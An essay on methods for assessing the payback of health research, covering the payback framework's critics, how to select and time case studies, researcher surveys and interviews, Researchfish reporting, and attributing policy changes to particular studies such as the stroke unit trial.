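Standard questions can fail to distinguish direct effects from those that came through policy. The programme's survey asked its researchers whether their findings had changed behaviour "either directly or through the application of research-informed policies", so a yes could mean either. To separate the two, the assessor needs to know when a hospital changed its practice and when the relevant guideline appeared. A change that came before the guideline cannot be a result of it. A later change is harder to interpret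 because the doctors may have read both the research and the guideline.

### The objection that the model is too linear

Critics object that research seldom follows the framework's numbered stages from an idea to better health. Belcher, Davel and Claus (2020), in *A refined method for theory-based evaluation of the societal impacts of research*, acknowledge the feedback loops but argue that the underlying theory is still linear, with researchers producing knowledge that other people then use. They add that the framework deals poorly with changes in attitudes, skills and relationships, which may have more influence than the knowledge does. They were presenting their own method, so they had some reason to emphasise the weaknesses of other methods.

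However, Greenhalgh and colleagues, who include Hanney, report much that supports the objection. Policymakers more often use research for general enlightenment, or to justify a course they have already chosen, than to make a particular decision. One study they describe, of how social scientists at a Welsh university helped local businesses, found "a mesh of formal and informal collaborations" and few if any direct links from a piece of research to an impact. Clinical trials probably fit the model better than such work does, because a guideline panel has an obvious use for them.

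Even the stroke trial doesn't follow the stages exactly in order. An editorial published with the main *Lancet* paper noted that guidelines had already stressed hospital care for people who had just had a stroke. The programme's monograph on the trial, a primary output, appeared only in 2005, after guidelines in England and Scotland had cited the *Lancet* paper.

The model is meant only as an aid to assessment. According to the 2007 report, it "does not attempt to model what in practice may be a very variable process". *The 'Payback Framework' explained* (Donovan and Hanney, 2011) presents it as a research tool with a common structure, so that assessors record the same kinds of information about each project and can compare cases.

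This is a good answer to the complaint that the diagram is inaccurate. The stroke case study follows the headings in order and still covers the rejected proposal and the earlier guidelines. Common headings are also useful because projects differ so much. Sixteen case studies would be hard to compare if each followed the history of its own project.

The reply is less convincing about how the headings affect the search. An assessor who starts from one project and works through the headings will mostly find effects that can be traced through its publications. Suppose a health official gradually changed her mind about stroke care after years of conversations with several researchers, including Kalra. No stage is an obvious place to look for that, and the assessor would probably learn of it only if somebody mentioned it in an interview.

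The framework's users sometimes treat it as a description of how research works, not just a set of headings. *Conducting retrospective impact analysis to inform a medical research charity's funding strategies*, a 2013 assessment, led by Hanney, of Asthma UK's research, makes a modest claim of this kind when it says that the logic model presents "a simplified version of the processes involved". The Thai study of 2026, *Supporting evidence-informed policy*, describes the framework as a progression from initial inputs to final outcomes. *Looking both ways*, a 2018 review of assessment methods, goes further and credits it with trying to capture interactions and feedback.

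The reply also does not apply to a funder that ranks projects by the stage they have reached. Calling a project at stage 5 more successful than one at stage 4 assumes that the stages are a real sequence, which the authors say they are not. It is better to date every entry, keep the ones that are out of order, and ask the people who used the research what else influenced them.

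## Choosing which research to assess, and when

The stroke trial suited the payback framework well because it had one main grant, a clear result and a few papers that guideline writers could cite. Much research is harder to separate from the work around it. An assessor first has to decide what counts as one piece of research, which pieces to study, and how many years to wait before studying them. Each decision affects how much payback the assessor finds.

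### A project, a body of work or a programme

Funders award grants one at a time and keep a file on each, so they tend to think of research in terms of grants, but the people who use research usually don't. In *Flows of Knowledge, Expertise and Influence*, Meagher, Lyall and Nutley (2008) assessed 134 psychology awards that Britain's Economic and Social Research Council had made to researchers who proposed their own topics. Of the award-holders who answered the team's survey, 57% thought their research had had an effect outside academia, though they found it hard to document. The research users the team interviewed generally did not know the findings of any particular grant, but they knew a researcher's work as a whole, typically several projects with several funders, and had come to trust it over time.

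Suppose a psychologist has held five grants for research on interviewing witnesses, and a police force rewrites its training after years of talking to her. An assessor who studies only the third grant can credit it with the whole change, which is too generous, or with none of it, because no police document cites it. Assessing the five grants together makes more sense, but if one funder paid for only two of them, the assessor learns less about what that funder's money achieved.

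The Arthritis Research Campaign's assessors had this difficulty in a pilot study of a project that belonged to a longer stream of work the charity had funded. Hanney and colleagues tried to limit what the case study covered, but they do not give a rule for doing so. One reasonable rule is to include another grant if the findings that people used depended on its data or methods, and to leave it out if it shares only a topic and a researcher. The assessor should settle the rule before looking for impacts, because it is tempting to widen the boundary later to include a success.

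A programme can achieve more than its projects would have done separately. Hanney and colleagues, in their 2017 review of 36 programmes, describe one on reproductive health in Guatemala that ran for several five-year funding cycles. Over that time the researchers accumulated evidence and built working relationships with the people who ran the services, which eventually led to changes in care. The assessors scored 22 of its 44 projects and found that the organisation responsible for services had acted on the results of 14, but these project-level figures don't measure the relationships built across the programme.

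Programmes and research centres can also employ staff to keep in touch with users, which a researcher with a single grant can rarely afford. Meagher and colleagues suggest that this gives programmes and centres greater potential for impact, although their study did not include any. The assessment of Asthma UK's research provides some support for this idea. According to Greenhalgh and colleagues, only a small number of the charity's projects and fellowships led to wider impacts, and the significant examples came especially from the professorial chairs it funded.

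Counting the projects that had an impact can understate what a programme achieved, but it can also overstate it. If five projects all contribute to one guideline, an assessor who counts projects will report five with an impact on policy, although policy changed only once. The 2017 review compares programmes by the percentage of their projects that reported some impact. The median was 35% for policy, 32% for clinical practice and 27% for health or health services. A funder can use these figures to judge how often its projects contribute to a change, but they don't measure how much change a programme produced. To assess that, the assessor should list each separate change and the projects that contributed to it.

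### Which cases to study

The Arthritis Research Campaign's assessors planned to choose their 16 cases deliberately (purposive selection) to cover four kinds of funding (institute grants, programme grants, project grants and fellowships) and three kinds of researcher (basic scientists, clinicians, and allied health professionals such as physiotherapists). They would first list the publications of the charity's principal investigators and classify the investigators by the journals' impact factors. They would then draw shortlists from the top tenth and the middle of the range, and the charity's Development Committee would advise on the final choice.

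Hanney and colleagues rejected even stratified sampling, in which the assessor groups projects and draws some from each group, because most impact usually comes from a small number of studies. If 10 of a funder's 200 projects produced nearly all the impact, for example, a random sample of 16 would include none of the ten about 43% of the time and only one about 39% of the time. The funder could pay for 16 case studies and learn very little about how its research succeeds.

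Purposive selection makes it more likely that the chosen cases will have benefits to study. It can show that a particular kind of grant can produce a particular kind of benefit, and how, but not how often this happens. Four kinds of funding and three kinds of researcher make 12 combinations, so 16 cases allow little more than one for each. RAND's *The Returns from Arthritis Research Volume 1*, which presents the finished evaluation, concludes that short, focused project grants provide value. The cases can support that conclusion, but they would be weak evidence that project grants provide more value than fellowships.

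Choosing researchers by their journals also favours academic impact. A physiotherapist who changed treatment across the country but published in a practitioners' journal with no impact factor might not have appeared on either shortlist.

Purposive selection causes a further problem when the assessor wants to explain success. Meagher and colleagues chose likely success stories for their case studies, and looked for award-holders who had close connections with users or were willing to reflect on how impact comes about. They concluded that impact is most likely to arise from two-way contact between researchers and users. They may well be right, since their survey, their focus groups and earlier work by others also support this conclusion. But the case studies support it less than they seem to, because contact with users was one of the reasons for choosing them.

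Random selection gives unsuccessful projects the same chance of being assessed as successful ones. The Health Technology Assessment programme's 16 case studies were chosen at random from the projects in its survey, and the three-country cardiovascular study also selected its cases at random. This gives a funder some basis for generalising, but estimates from so few cases are imprecise. If 4 of 16 randomly chosen projects have changed policy, the best estimate for the whole portfolio is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 52%.

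Stratified random selection can make the few exceptional projects more likely to appear if the assessor groups projects by apparent success. Grouping them by type of funding ensures only that every type is included. Suppose a short survey suggests that 20 of the 200 projects are promising. The assessor draws eight of those and eight of the other 180, and finds that six of the promising projects and one of the others have changed policy. That is 7 of the 16 cases, or 44%, but scaling each group up to its real size gives an estimate of 15 promising projects and about 22 others, or roughly 19% of the portfolio.

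This produces plenty of successes to study and a fairer estimate of how common they are. The estimate is still fragile because one unexpected success accounts for more than half of it. It also depends on someone identifying which projects look promising, which is hard when researchers do not always know who has used their work.

To avoid sampling, the arthritis charity later used a tick-box web questionnaire designed to cover its entire portfolio (Wooding, Nason and colleagues, 2009, *Mapping the impact*). It took most researchers less than an hour. The charity could use the answers to compare types of grant, which 16 case studies do not allow. However, a ticked box doesn't explain how a finding reached patients. A funder that can afford both methods should probably survey everyone first and use the answers to choose its case studies.

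### How long to wait

The longer an assessor waits, the more benefits there will be to find, but the harder they will be to trace. Researchers forget what they did or move elsewhere, and files go missing. The Arthritis Research Campaign had a computerised database of all its grants from 1990 onwards, but only paper records of unknown completeness for earlier ones. Its assessors chose grants awarded between 1990 and 1994, which were 10 to 14 years old when the methods paper appeared. Waiting also risks the funder replacing the schemes under assessment before the results arrive.

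Final reports from researchers come much too early to show impact. The Economic and Social Research Council required them as soon as an award ended, and Meagher and colleagues found that they seldom, if ever, contained evidence of actual impact. Their study, published in 2008, covered awards that had ended several years earlier, in 1998, 2001 and 2004. Even so, most of the effects they found were small, often local steps towards an impact.

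An early assessment can also give too favourable a picture of the findings. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) cites a review which found that clinical trials with positive results took four to five years to be published, while those with negative or null results took six to eight. An assessor who looked after five years would therefore find most of the positive results but few of the negative or null ones.

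### What the 17 years measures

People often say that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris and colleagues looked for the evidence behind such claims and found 23 papers that had measured delays in health research. Few were comparable, because they measured between different events. Several had arrived at 17 years by different routes:

- Balas and Boren added together average times from separate studies of separate steps, from original research to use in practice. One of those steps had taken anywhere from 6 to 13 years, and allowing for this gives a total of 17 to 23 years.
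- Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of research papers. Three advances took 17 years, and the others took 13 and 21.
- Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market, with 10 as the lower limit.

To estimate the returns from cardiovascular research, the Brunel group used a lag of 17 years, the average time between research and the clinical guidelines that cite it. The group found an average of 13 years from publication to guideline, then raised it to 17 to allow for the time from funding to publication and for other studies.

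The average time from a paper's publication to its citation in a guideline is not much use for deciding when to assess a project, because a guideline may cite last year's trial alongside laboratory work from decades ago. In an earlier study of UK guidelines, the median time was 8 years, but the longest was 49. The average also leaves out research that no guideline has ever cited, so it does not describe a typical project.

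Morris and colleagues suggest that the agreement on 17 years may partly reflect the limits of the records. Citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which would limit the delay that researchers can measure. Even so, the 17-year figure has gained considerable traction since their review, according to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, a paper about how a vaccine might take 17 months instead. The length of the delay also affects estimates of financial return. The Brunel group put the return from better health at 9% a year, but it would have been 13% with a delay of 10 years and 6% with a delay of 25.

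Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take*, followed several treatments and policies from discovery to widespread use in the UK. They defined discovery as the point when somebody had identified a clear intervention and selected it for testing. Some of the dates are estimates.

| Intervention | Years from discovery to first human research | Years from there to first policy statement | Years from policy to implementation | Total |
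|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early intervention for schizophrenia | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Olanzapine (an antipsychotic drug) | 4 | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Amlodipine (a heart drug) | 3 | 20 | 0 | 23 |
| Screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm | 0 | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| Smoking bans, from evidence on passive smoking | 14 | 24 | 1 | 39 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 8 | 48 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 24 | 10 | 49 |

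All the totals are longer than 17 years, mainly because they cover the whole history of an intervention. They also depend heavily on the chosen end point. A ban on television advertising came 26 years after smoking was linked to ill health, and a widespread ban came after 54. The case studies generally did not measure gains in health, which might have come later still. The table also includes only interventions that came into use, so it does not show how many others never did.

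Some of this time was well spent. Screening for aneurysms leads some men to have risky surgery for a swelling that would never have burst, so it was important to run a large trial first. Hanney and colleagues recommend calling the whole period "time elapsed" and using "time lag" only for delays that somebody could usefully have avoided.

A funder can assess a single project before the whole of this history has played out. Scottish guidelines relied on the stroke trial only two years after its main paper appeared. A trial that answers a question doctors are already asking might be ready for assessment within five years of publication, whereas a laboratory study might need 20 or more. A funder that assesses all its medical research after the same interval will therefore tend to favour the trials, and should at least compare trials with trials and laboratory studies with laboratory studies.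 AI research can reach users much faster than either kind of medical research.

### Assessing early

Few funders can wait 20 years to make decisions, so many assess research while most of its benefits are still uncertain. Donovan, Butler and colleagues did this for an Australian charity in *Evaluation of the impact of National Breast Cancer Foundation-funded research* (2014). They surveyed 242 researchers, of whom 153 replied, and added 16 purposively chosen case studies. Many of the projects had only recently finished. In the survey, 10% reported that their research had changed policy, and 29% expected it to. For clinical practice, 14% reported a change and 39% expected one.

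Asking about both was useful, because 10% alone would have made the research look less successful than it may turn out to be. But the expected impacts are forecasts by people with good reason to be optimistic about their own work, so an assessor should not add them to the impacts that have already occurred. The two groups may also overlap, since a researcher who has changed practice once can expect to do so again.

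People can easily give forecasts more authority than they deserve. Four years after the evaluation, the National Breast Cancer Foundation's *2017 annual report* quoted the 14% and the 39% to explain the basis for the foundation's new research strategy. By then, a second survey of the same researchers could have shown how many of their expectations had come true.

The European Union's public health projects show a similar gap. Hanney and colleagues report that 6% of the 70 completed projects had changed policy and 22% were expected to.

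But early assessments do not always produce low figures. When evaluators surveyed researchers in Active Living Research, an American programme on physical activity, only 16% of the grants had finished before the year of the evaluation. Yet 25% of the researchers reported an impact on policy. They could count a meeting with policymakers as an impact, and the impact could have come from research on active living in general. This loose definition makes the result hard to compare with the Australian 10%.

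The US National Institutes of Health's programme on mind-body interactions and health is a more puzzling case. Its evaluators used documents, publications, databases and interviews to assess the whole programme and its centres and projects. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that 34% of projects were claimed to have had an impact on policy and 48% led to improved health, although the assessment came too early to capture many of the "latent" outcomes. Figures for health benefits in the 2017 review ranged from 6% to 48%, so this programme's figure equals the highest.

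More projects improved health than influenced policy, which is surprising because health gains are supposed to come later. Practitioners may have adopted some of the findings directly, without waiting for a policy. Researchers may also have been generous about what counted as improved health. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a headline percentage, so an early assessment that reports large health gains needs at least as much checking as one that reports none.

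An early assessment can instead look for signs that impact is likely. Meagher and colleagues graded projects by their contact with users. The grades ranged from an exclusively academic approach, through recognising that the work might be relevant and planning to publicise it, to disseminating it and genuinely involving users during the project. These grades are available as soon as a project ends, but they are only a proxy for impact, because researchers can work closely with users who then lack the money or political support to act.

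A funder can make early answers more useful by asking researchers to be specific about the impact they expect. A researcher who expects to influence policy could name the guideline, the body that writes it and the date of its next revision. The funder would then know what to check some years later, and could learn how far to trust such forecasts.

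## Gathering and checking the evidence

No single source covers a project from its first idea to its effects on patients. An assessor usually begins with the funder's files and a survey of the principal investigators. The assessor then interviews the research team, followed by people who used the findings, before searching citation indexes and guidelines. Finally, the assessor sends a draft of each case study to the researchers for correction.

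One of the Health Technology Assessment programme's 16 case studies shows what each step can add. It looked at a review of ways to find people with inherited high cholesterol. According to Hanney and colleagues, databases held important information about the review's impact, and the questionnaire added more. Only the full case study showed that professional bodies in Europe had used the review in their guidelines, and how strongly it had influenced decisions in the UK.

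### Grant files

A grant file shows what the researchers proposed, what the funder changed and how much the work cost. It may also be the only record of a project that failed. The English programme had 258 projects due to finish by June 2003. The assessors left out 38 projects on research methods, which had moved to another programme, as well as ten that had stopped early and six that did not require a publication. This left the 204 projects in the survey.

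The survey's success rates apply only to projects that got as far as a draft final report, because it left out the ten abandoned projects, some of them trials that never started or could not recruit patients. Leaving them out was reasonable in a survey about benefits, but a funder that wants to account for all its spending should add them back.

The files can also be incomplete. The programme's contracts obliged researchers to report their publications for up to three years after a project ended, but its records listed 190 journal articles from the projects whose researchers answered the survey and omitted another 73 that those researchers knew of. The records of how the programme had chosen and tendered its topics also had gaps. UKRI, the UK's main public funder of research, explains that such gaps can occur in its own records of applications and awards because it does not collect them mainly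 for analysis, so details that staff do not need for their daily work may be missing.

Outside assessors may not see the project files. *The feasibility of determining the impact of primary health care research projects*, the Australian study of four primary care projects, was done without access to the original proposals or the referees' reports.

### Surveying the principal investigators

A survey is usually the only affordable way to ask about every project. It also picks up further grants, qualifications and talks, which funders often can't learn about any other way. For example, the English researchers reported 697 presentations, of which 55% were to academic audiences and only 8% to people who use health services.

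The assessors posted the questionnaires in May 2005, each with the funder's list of the project's publications for the researcher to correct. After two more mailings and a final email, they had valid replies for 133 of the 204 projects (65%). The average of 2.93 peer-reviewed publications per project is based on these replies. According to Raftery and colleagues, researchers also claimed that 73% of the projects had already influenced policy and that 42% had changed behaviour, for instance among doctors. Both published accounts give a higher figure for behaviour in their text, but their tables show 56 of the 133 projects, which is 42%.

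The results varied greatly with the type of project:

| Type of project | Replies | Had influenced policy | Had changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New studies, mainly trials | 38 of 62 | 66% | 45% |
| Reviews and other syntheses of existing research | 47 of 77 | 57% | 21% |
| Reports for NICE | 48 of 65 | 96% | 60% |
| All projects | 133 of 204 | 73% | 42% |

NICE, then called the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence, issues guidance on which treatments the NHS should provide. It needed these reports for its decisions, which helps explain why nearly all of them influenced policy. When they are excluded, the policy figure falls to about 60%, which is a better guide to what other research programmes might achieve.

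### Missing and mistaken answers

The researchers who did not reply seem to have had slightly less successful projects. In the funder's records, their projects averaged 1.13 journal articles, compared with 1.43 for those who replied, and their reports had fewer online visits. Researchers on older projects were also less likely to reply, partly because some lead researchers had died, retired or moved abroad.

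If the funder's records missed the same share of articles for projects with and without a survey reply, the projects without a reply had about 1.56 articles each. The average for all 204 projects, excluding monographs, would then be about 1.83 instead of the survey's 1.98, a fairly small bias in the publication count.

There is no similar way to correct the figures for policy. The true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the 71 missing projects influenced policy, to 82%, if all of them did. It is probably a little below 73%, because the missing projects had weaker publication records, but the survey can't show how far below.

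The answers may also be wrong, since researchers have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Nearly everyone who had written a report for NICE claimed an impact on policy, including at least one whose findings NICE had considered before making a decision that did not match them.

Researchers can also understate their impact. Some said they could not know whether doctors had changed their practice. Others pointed out that the questionnaire had no place for research that confirmed existing practice. The National Screening Committee often used the programme's research to decide against introducing new screening, and Hanney and colleagues suspect that some researchers did not recognise this as an impact.

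The assessors scored the 16 case-study projects before and after the interviews and concluded that most researchers had not exaggerated. This is somewhat reassuring, but much of the new evidence came from the same researchers, so the comparison was not an independent check.

### The Hong Kong survey

Kwan, Johnston and colleagues (2007) achieved a higher response rate in *A systematic evaluation of payback of publicly funded health and health services*. They surveyed all 205 completed projects from a Hong Kong government fund and received 178 replies, or 87%. They sent reminders every two to four weeks by email, fax or telephone, and approached a co-investigator if the principal investigator had left Hong Kong. Even so, they received replies for only 78% of the projects that had finished more than seven years earlier, compared with 94% of the more recent ones.

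The researchers reported that 35% of the projects had influenced policy, 49% had changed behaviour and 42% had benefited health services. Kwan and colleagues then looked for factors associated with these results, after allowing for differences in funding, duration, publications and type of institution. For policy, they found two:

- Researchers who had joined a health policy or advisory committee after the project had 10.5 times the odds of reporting an influence on policy (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 26.8).
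- Researchers who had been in contact with potential users before or during the project had 2.5 times the odds (1.2 to 5.3).

The number of peer-reviewed publications made no detectable difference. The paper also links these factors to changes in behaviour and to health service benefits, but its text and table match the figures to opposite outcomes, so it is safer to rely only on the policy results.

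If researchers outside these committees had a 25% chance of influencing policy, odds 10.5 times higher would give committee members a chance of about 78%, which is roughly three times as high rather than 10.5 times. That is still a very strong association, but it has several possible explanations. Committee members may have put their own findings into policy. They may also have won their places because their research was already influential, especially as the questionnaire asked about committee work that the project had led to. Or they may have been better placed to see policymakers use their research, while equally influential researchers outside the committees never heard that theirs had been used. A survey of researchers cannot separate these explanations, so it doesn't show funders that putting more researchers on committees would multiply their influence.

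Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have misremembered or misjudged the effects of the research, and that the team could not verify every claim. The team included staff from the government's research office, although the paper declares no competing interests. Both the evaluators and the researchers therefore had some reason to want the fund to do well.

### Interviews with researchers and users

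Interviews are the best way to find out how a piece of research came to have an effect, or why it had none. The principal investigator is a good person to interview first, because they can usually name the people who used the findings and the documents that mention them. Before the interview, the English assessors read the project's monograph, if there was one, and usually at least one of its papers. Afterwards, they checked any documents the researcher had offered as proof of impact.

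The assessors had also intended to interview independent people who might know about the impact, but did not have the time or money. The lack of these interviews is the main weakness of the 16 case studies. Eleven describe some influence on national policy, but in each case the assessors had only the researchers' accounts and the documents they could find.

Non-response also affects interviews. The assessors sorted the projects into high, medium and low impact, mostly from the questionnaire answers, and then chose case studies at random. They had to replace several because the lead researcher was abroad, declined to take part or could not be found. The case studies therefore offer little information about projects whose researchers did not want to discuss them.

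The Australian assessors interviewed six of the ten people whom the lead investigators had approached because they might have used the research, and a seventh sent a short statement. The interviews were informative, but the participants had strong relationships with the investigators who had nominated them. An assessor should also look for users the researchers have not suggested, such as a member of the relevant guideline panel or the manager of a service that the findings should have affected.

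Even good interviews left a lot unknown. The Australian investigators could say much more about publications, training and local policy than about the wider health system or the economy. In one project, both lead investigators had moved away and changed their research interests, so they knew little about what had happened since. Some researchers and users could describe plausible benefits to patients but had no evidence that these had occurred.

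Two of the Australian projects also had findings that gave little reason to change practice. One was a trial in which the treatment did no better than the alternative. The other examined the quality of procedures in rural practices and found no general problem. Scoring either as a failure for not changing practice would be a mistake, so the assessor needs to understand the findings before asking what people did with them.

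### Searching citation indexes and guidelines

Bibliometric searches can find researchers who used the work without telling its authors, if the index covers the right journals. Only one of the seven peer-reviewed papers from the Australian projects appeared in a journal covered by Web of Science, the main citation index the assessors used. Another index, Scopus, covered four. The assessors also found the lead investigators' own lists of papers more reliable than database searches, because it was hard to tell from a database which papers came from a particular project.

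Searching guidelines can reveal influence on policy that the researchers don't know about. The English assessors searched NICE and Scottish guidelines, Cochrane reviews and sources of advice for clinicians. They also checked whether any papers citing each project's main article were guidelines or reviews. As with the stroke trial, they read the citing passages where possible. For example, the national plan for older people's services cites another of the programme's trials as its only evidence that counselling in primary care may help people with milder depression.

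But many decisions leave no public record. In most cases, the Australian assessors could not obtain policy or organisational documents that confirmed an impact. The reports and media articles that the investigators supplied were better evidence that they had publicised their findings than that anyone had used them. All the lead investigators said they had presented their work many times, but only one could provide a list of conference presentations. Committee work and chance meetings seem to have mattered too, and were even harder to trace. The assessors suggest that investigators might have known more about their impact if they had recorded and followed up their contacts with potential users.

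Search results also go out of date quickly. Some of the English projects gained new influence on policy while the assessors were still writing about them, so the team repeated its citation searches for all 16 projects in October 2006. Otherwise, projects searched later would have had an unfair advantage over those searched earlier.

### Reviewing the draft

The English assessors sent each draft case study to the main interviewee and amended it in response to their comments. This can correct mistakes about dates, funding and people, and may remind the researcher of an effect nobody had mentioned. However, researchers are more likely to object to a draft that understates their achievements than to one that overstates them. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence of any new claim, and keep the earlier draft so that others can see what changed.

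Confidentiality matters here too. The Australian project had an advisory committee of prominent researchers who might later have a say in funding decisions. The assessors withheld recordings and transcripts from the committee and let participants comment on the draft report before the committee saw it. Without these protections, researchers might have been reluctant to discuss what went wrong.

Some of the assessors had ties to the programme or to the framework. The English programme commissioned its own assessment and specified the payback framework in its instructions. James Raftery, who analysed the survey results, became part-time director of the programme's coordinating centre in May 2005, the month the questionnaires went out. Two others involved in the work had part-time jobs at the centre, and Buxton and Hanney had an interest in seeing people use their framework.

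The 2007 report declares these ties and leaves readers to judge whether they caused any bias. Raftery and colleagues later wrote that an independent advisory group had reduced the risk of bias by supervising the work. But that group included people from the coordinating centre, NICE and the Department of Health, so it was not independent of the programme or its users. The ties are a reason to trust results that an outsider could check, such as the publication counts, more than judgements about how much a project influenced policy, though they don't show that any of the results are wrong.

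### The cost in labour

The work takes a long time. The Australian assessors sent 39 repeat emails and made 19 telephone calls to arrange 13 interviews about four projects. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and every hour of recording took about three hours to transcribe. Analysing the material and writing it up took one research officer about 15 days. The total was roughly six working days per project, not counting the time spent finding people. At that rate, case studies of all 204 English projects would have taken one person more than five years. Automatic transcription would reduce the total today, but most of the time went on analysis and writing.

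*An approach to measuring and encouraging research translation and research impact* (Searles, Doran and colleagues, 2016) suggests that this burden may be one reason funders rarely measure impact routinely. Its method, based partly on the payback framework, is designed to collect data as the research goes along. The Australian assessors proposed a cheaper follow-up to their own study that would replace the interviews with a survey of lead investigators. This would save a great deal of work but lose the users' accounts, which were among the most useful evidence they had collected.

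### Annual reporting through Researchfish

Another way to save labour is to ask researchers for a little information every year. Researchfish, an online system that many British funders use, collects reports in 11 categories, including publications, further funding, and influence on policy and practice. It links each entry to a grant, so a funder can add up the results of a whole programme. Greenhalgh and colleagues say such a database could overcome some of the problems of expensive, one-off case studies if researchers fill in their reports consistently and accurately.

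It should certainly reduce non-response, because researchers report while they still remember the work and often have no choice about replying. The University of Manchester's *Reminder to fill in research evaluation for funders* (2026) warns staff that completing a return is a condition of funding if the funder asks for one, and that they risk sanctions if they don't. But the threat of sanctions doesn't encourage researchers to find out whether hospitals have adopted their findings. The information still comes from the researchers, and none of the 11 categories is specifically about patients' health.

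Recent evidence about the quality of the data is limited, but not encouraging. In 2025, Carlin and Rainer examined the software that researchers had reported in Gateway to Research, UKRI's public database of projects and their outcomes. A quarter of the entries had no link to the software, and 45% had a web address that was missing or wrong. An assessor could not easily verify many of these entries, even though software is easy to link to. The findings don't show how many outputs researchers had failed to report, or how good the entries on policy are.

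The database also covers only funders that pay to join. If a charity outside the system paid for half of a project, the records may credit only the member funders. Comparing funders is also becoming harder. According to the University of Cambridge's *Research outcomes and Researchfish*, UKRI is introducing questions about public engagement that will differ from those of other funders. For jointly funded grants, the questions will depend on which funder administers the award.

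OpenAlex's *After Researchfish* proposes a way to reduce the work for researchers too. Funders would find likely publications in open databases and ask researchers only to confirm which grant had paid for them. OpenAlex runs one of these databases, so it has an interest in the idea. But Hanney and colleagues recommended something similar in 2007, after finding many articles missing from the English programme's records.

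How well this works depends on whether the databases record who funded each paper. Kramer and de Jonge (2022), in *The availability and completeness of open funder metadata*, examined 5,004 publications that researchers had attributed to Dutch Research Council funding. They found that the funding information in Crossref, an open register of publications, was more complete for some publishers than for others. A funder that relied on Crossref would therefore miss some papers, and more from some publishers than others.

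Automatic matching and annual returns can replace much of the work of compiling lists, but not interviews with users or a careful reading of guidelines. For the English programme, Hanney and colleagues suggested sending each researcher a questionnaire roughly three years after the project's final report appeared, and making a reply a condition of the contract if necessary. The programme could then use the answers to choose projects for short case studies. This would spread the cost over time and reach most researchers before they had moved on, although effects that took longer than three years would need a second questionnaire.

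## Deciding how much credit the research deserves

When a guideline cites a trial and hospitals follow the guideline, the trial's funder would like to say that the trial changed care. That claim could mean that the guideline panel cited the trial, that the trial influenced the panel's recommendation, or that the panel would have recommended something else without it. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

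| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How the claim could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The panel cited the research | The guideline's reference list | The citation may only give background |
| The research influenced the recommendation | The passage that relies on it; minutes and drafts; interviews with panel members | The panel may have made up its mind before adding the citation |
| The recommendation would have been different without the research | Other studies available at the time; trends in practice beforehand; decisions in places that lacked the research | Another study might have had the same effect a year later |

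The last claim is about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the research. An assessor needs some view of it to judge attribution, or how much of a change is due to a particular piece of research.

Hanney thinks direct citation in a guideline is perhaps the most common way a study affects policy. It is also the easiest to verify. But *Assessing research impact in academic clinical medicine*, a study of Oxford's medical research, treats such a citation only as a sign that other experts found the work useful, with no guarantee that anyone's health improved. Research can also influence decisions without being cited, as with many hospital decisions or changes inside AI companies, and the assessor then depends on interviews and internal documents.

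### Recording the state of knowledge

An assessor using the payback framework approaches the counterfactual by finding out what people already knew when the project began. Greenhalgh and colleagues suggest that this information can help with attribution, and that a record of other work in the field at the time may reveal a counterfactual. The assessor would list the existing trials and reviews, the guidelines then in force, and any other team working on the same question. If three similar trials were about to report, the project probably made less difference than if nobody else was studying the problem.

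A description of the field at the start is useful but incomplete, because it cannot show how the field would have developed without the research. A rival trial might have failed to recruit patients, or another team might have begun work a year later. The assessor should therefore list the available evidence again at the date of the decision. Even then, the list only makes some counterfactuals more plausible than others. Raftery and colleagues could not specify the counterfactual for any of the English programme's 16 case studies, including those with clear examples of impact.

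There is a strong case that the programme's depression trial influenced the national plan, because it was the only evidence the plan cited on counselling for older people. The case that the plan would have been different without the trial is weaker, because policymakers could have relied on expert opinion or might have found another trial. The plan's wording is also cautious and doesn't show that any health service offered more counselling as a result.

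The stroke trial presents the opposite problem. Several guidelines relied on it and care changed a great deal, but Raftery and colleagues think policy and practice were probably already moving towards stroke units. They still judge that the trial's high-quality evidence helped to promote the change. In a case like this, it makes more sense to ask how much sooner the change came because of the trial than whether it would have happened at all. Suppose the share of patients in stroke units had been rising by three percentage points a year before the trial and rose by five afterwards. The assessor could credit the trial with up to two points a year, provided that nothing else sped up the change and the earlier rise would not have slowed without the trial. The number of other studies cited is a poor guide to a project's importance, because a project can deserve most of the credit for a small change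 or a little of the credit for a large one.

### Forward and backward tracing

Most payback assessments use forward tracing, which starts from a project and looks for its effects. Raftery and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate those effects, although it helps to show that they exist. This can happen because the assessor interviews the project's own researchers and searches each guideline for the project's name, but doesn't examine the guideline's other references as closely. If five assessors did this for five different trials, each might conclude that their own trial was responsible for the same recommendation.

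Backward tracing means starting from a change and looking for all the research behind it. *Evaluating “payback” on biomedical research from papers cited in clinical guidelines* (Grant, Cottrell and colleagues, 2000) did this for 15 British guidelines on conditions such as asthma, back pain and dementia. The guidelines contained 2,501 references, of which 2,043 were to papers in research journals. The team found 1,761 of these papers and recorded where their authors worked and what kind of research the journals published.

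About 25% of the papers had British authors, although Britain produced only about 10% of the world's biomedical papers. Only four of the 1,761 papers came from basic-science journals. The team then took small samples of the papers' references, and of the references in those, until it had covered four generations of research. Basic science made up 8% of the fourth generation, still well below its 25% share of British biomedical papers.

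A funder of laboratory research would therefore get little credit from guidelines, even after tracing citations back several steps. Perhaps laboratory research contributes less to medicine than people assume. Grant and colleagues also suggest that its results might spread through medical education or unwritten knowledge, which reference lists would miss.

Backward tracing shows how much other research a decision drew on, which forward tracing tends to hide. But the method used by Grant and colleagues counts every reference equally, whether it is a decisive trial or a paper cited for background. It also covers only research that was cited, so it could not show how many relevant papers the guideline writers had ignored. An assessor who starts from a funder's list of projects will find the ones that led nowhere.

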